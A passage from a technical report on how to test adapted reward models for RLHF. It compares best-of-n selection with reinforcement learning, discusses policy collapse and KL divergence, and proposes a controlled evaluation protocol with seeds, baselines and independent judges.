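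The improvement was also limited to selection. Li and colleagues used DPO to train the policy on pairs of its own captions, with randomly labelled pairs as a control. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with the checkers' labels and to 41.2% with random ones. Pairs chosen by an altered-caption model lowered it to 39.0%, but they also made the captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes. Given the random control, these drops are not good evidence that the labels helped.

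CHAIR both supplied the training labels for captions and measured the result, so the study shows that the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, but not that they were better in general. Li and colleagues say that showing general improvement would require a separate measure. They repeated the selection experiment with generated images and found a gain of 5.4 points over random choice, but one program again did both the labelling and the judging.

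### Why best-of-n is not enough

Best-of-n takes much less compute than reinforcement learning because it trains no policy, but it can miss the failures that matter most. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared two models that score each step of a maths solution. One learned from human labels for every step, and the other from a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. Both used the same solutions and architecture.

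In best-of-8 selection, the two reward models had almost the same average accuracy, 60.0% and 60.1%. Eight other reward models in the same test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguished between the models.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, changing only the source of the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter maths policy, training on the supervised reward model collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. Training on the unsupervised one finished and reached an average accuracy of 54.3%, slightly above the 52.6% from rewarding correct final answers. The same happened with a smaller maths policy, although the collapse took several hundred steps. With a general-purpose policy, both reward models eventually failed. The researchers don't yet know why the unsupervised one is more robust.

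The gap between the two tests is less surprising given how far each moves the output distribution, measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling moves it by at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for eight samples and 3.2 for 64. Some of the policies in the OCRM experiments moved by tens of units. A best-of-8 test therefore gives little evidence of how a reward model scores responses that far from the starting policy.

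### A sound test of an adapted reward model

A comparison that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Train the adapted reward model and its controls on the same labels, with at least three random seeds each.
2. Use each one for best-of-n selection at several values of n, and for reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, prompts and number of samples. Allow every reward model the same number of trials to tune the KL penalty.
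3. Save the policy at fixed KL divergences, and have a judge that supplied no training labels score the saved versions.
4. Label a few hundred pairs of responses from the first and last policies, and measure each reward model's accuracy on them.

Step 3 holds the divergences fixed because, at equal settings, a reward model with larger scores pushes the policy harder during training. Yang and colleagues list their PPO settings in detail but give no KL coefficient, so it is hard to tell how far each policy moved.

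Results at equal numbers of training steps are worth reporting alongside results at equal divergence, because the two comparisons can favour different reward models. Razin and colleagues found that high reward variance made training faster, while accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less divergence. The whole run is also worth showing. Gadetsky and colleagues evaluated some collapsing runs at the last checkpoint before the failure, where the supervised reward model looked competitive, but a developer without correct answers to check against might not know when to stop training.

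Each added component needs its own control, such as equal weights for OCRM or random labels for pseudo-labelling. An untrained baseline is also useful. On difficult questions about images, Li and colleagues' trained reward model picked the right answer 77.6% of the time, but choosing the answer to which a language model gave the highest probability was right 76.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

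These controls have to include training a policy. Yang and colleagues removed CausalRM's components one at a time but trained no policies with the reduced reward models. They measured only how sensitive the rewards were to length and how accurately the models ranked pairs, and their results show that pairwise accuracy doesn't reliably predict how a policy will turn out. The version without the split between relevant and irrelevant features scored 82.5% on the new datasets, half a point below the standard model, but it is equivalent to InfoRM, whose policy collapsed.

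Step 4 shows whether a better policy came from a more accurate reward. If the policy improved but the adapted reward model ranks the policy's responses no better than the control does, the improvement probably came from something else, such as extra training or wider score gaps.

### Objections to testing with policies

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute. In the CausalRM experiments, each PPO run on maths took 26 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, four times as long as training the reward model. The results also vary between seeds, and in the OCRM experiments the win rates of PPO policies had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With that much variation, three runs for each of two reward models are enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points, and the six runs would take about a week on one such machine. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take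 15 runs for each model and more than a month.

Many of the gains in this report are no larger than that, so few of the experiments behind them could have shown whether the gains were real. But noise varies between tasks. Yang and colleagues' policies trained with the standard reward model differed by only 0.6 points between runs, so three runs are plenty for that task. A developer can also save most of the compute by screening reward models first. Editing final answers, checking accuracy on the policy's own responses and running best-of-64 will eliminate some candidates, and only the rest need to be tested with reinforcement learning.

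*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that although the aim is a good policy, accuracy measures how well a reward model has learned people's preferences more directly than policy performance does. Policy results also depend on everything else in the training run. This is a good reason to report accuracy alongside policy results, but not in place of them.

The outcome also depends on the optimiser and the starting policy. A reward model that fails under PPO with a weak penalty may work well with a strong one. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that no test can avoid this dependence, because the best reward model for training differs from one policy to another. A developer with one policy and one training method can test that combination, but a paper that recommends an adaptation method for general use needs to test it on at least two policy families and with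 at least two algorithms.

The last objection is that the gold reward model used as the judge may overrate the same responses as the learned one, which would make a failure look like a success. In the 1,000-response example, if the gold model also gave the five worst responses 1.1, the learned model would appear to have 100% accuracy and no regret. This is a real risk when both models come from the same family or were trained on similar data.

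Yang and colleagues partly addressed this problem for their dialogue policies, which they built on a Qwen model and first judged with another, Qwen3-Max. They repeated the comparison using models from two other companies as judges. On new datasets, CausalRM's policy beat GoalRM's with all three judges. Its lead (wins minus losses) was 13.8 points with Qwen3-Max, but 11.9 and 9.3 points with the other two. All three judges are language models, so they could still favor the same style.

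Tasks with checkable answers avoid most of this problem, as long as someone also reads the answers that the checker can't parse. For open-ended writing, people have to judge at least a sample. With 200 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is too imprecise to rank two good methods but easily precise enough to detect a policy that has stopped finishing its answers.
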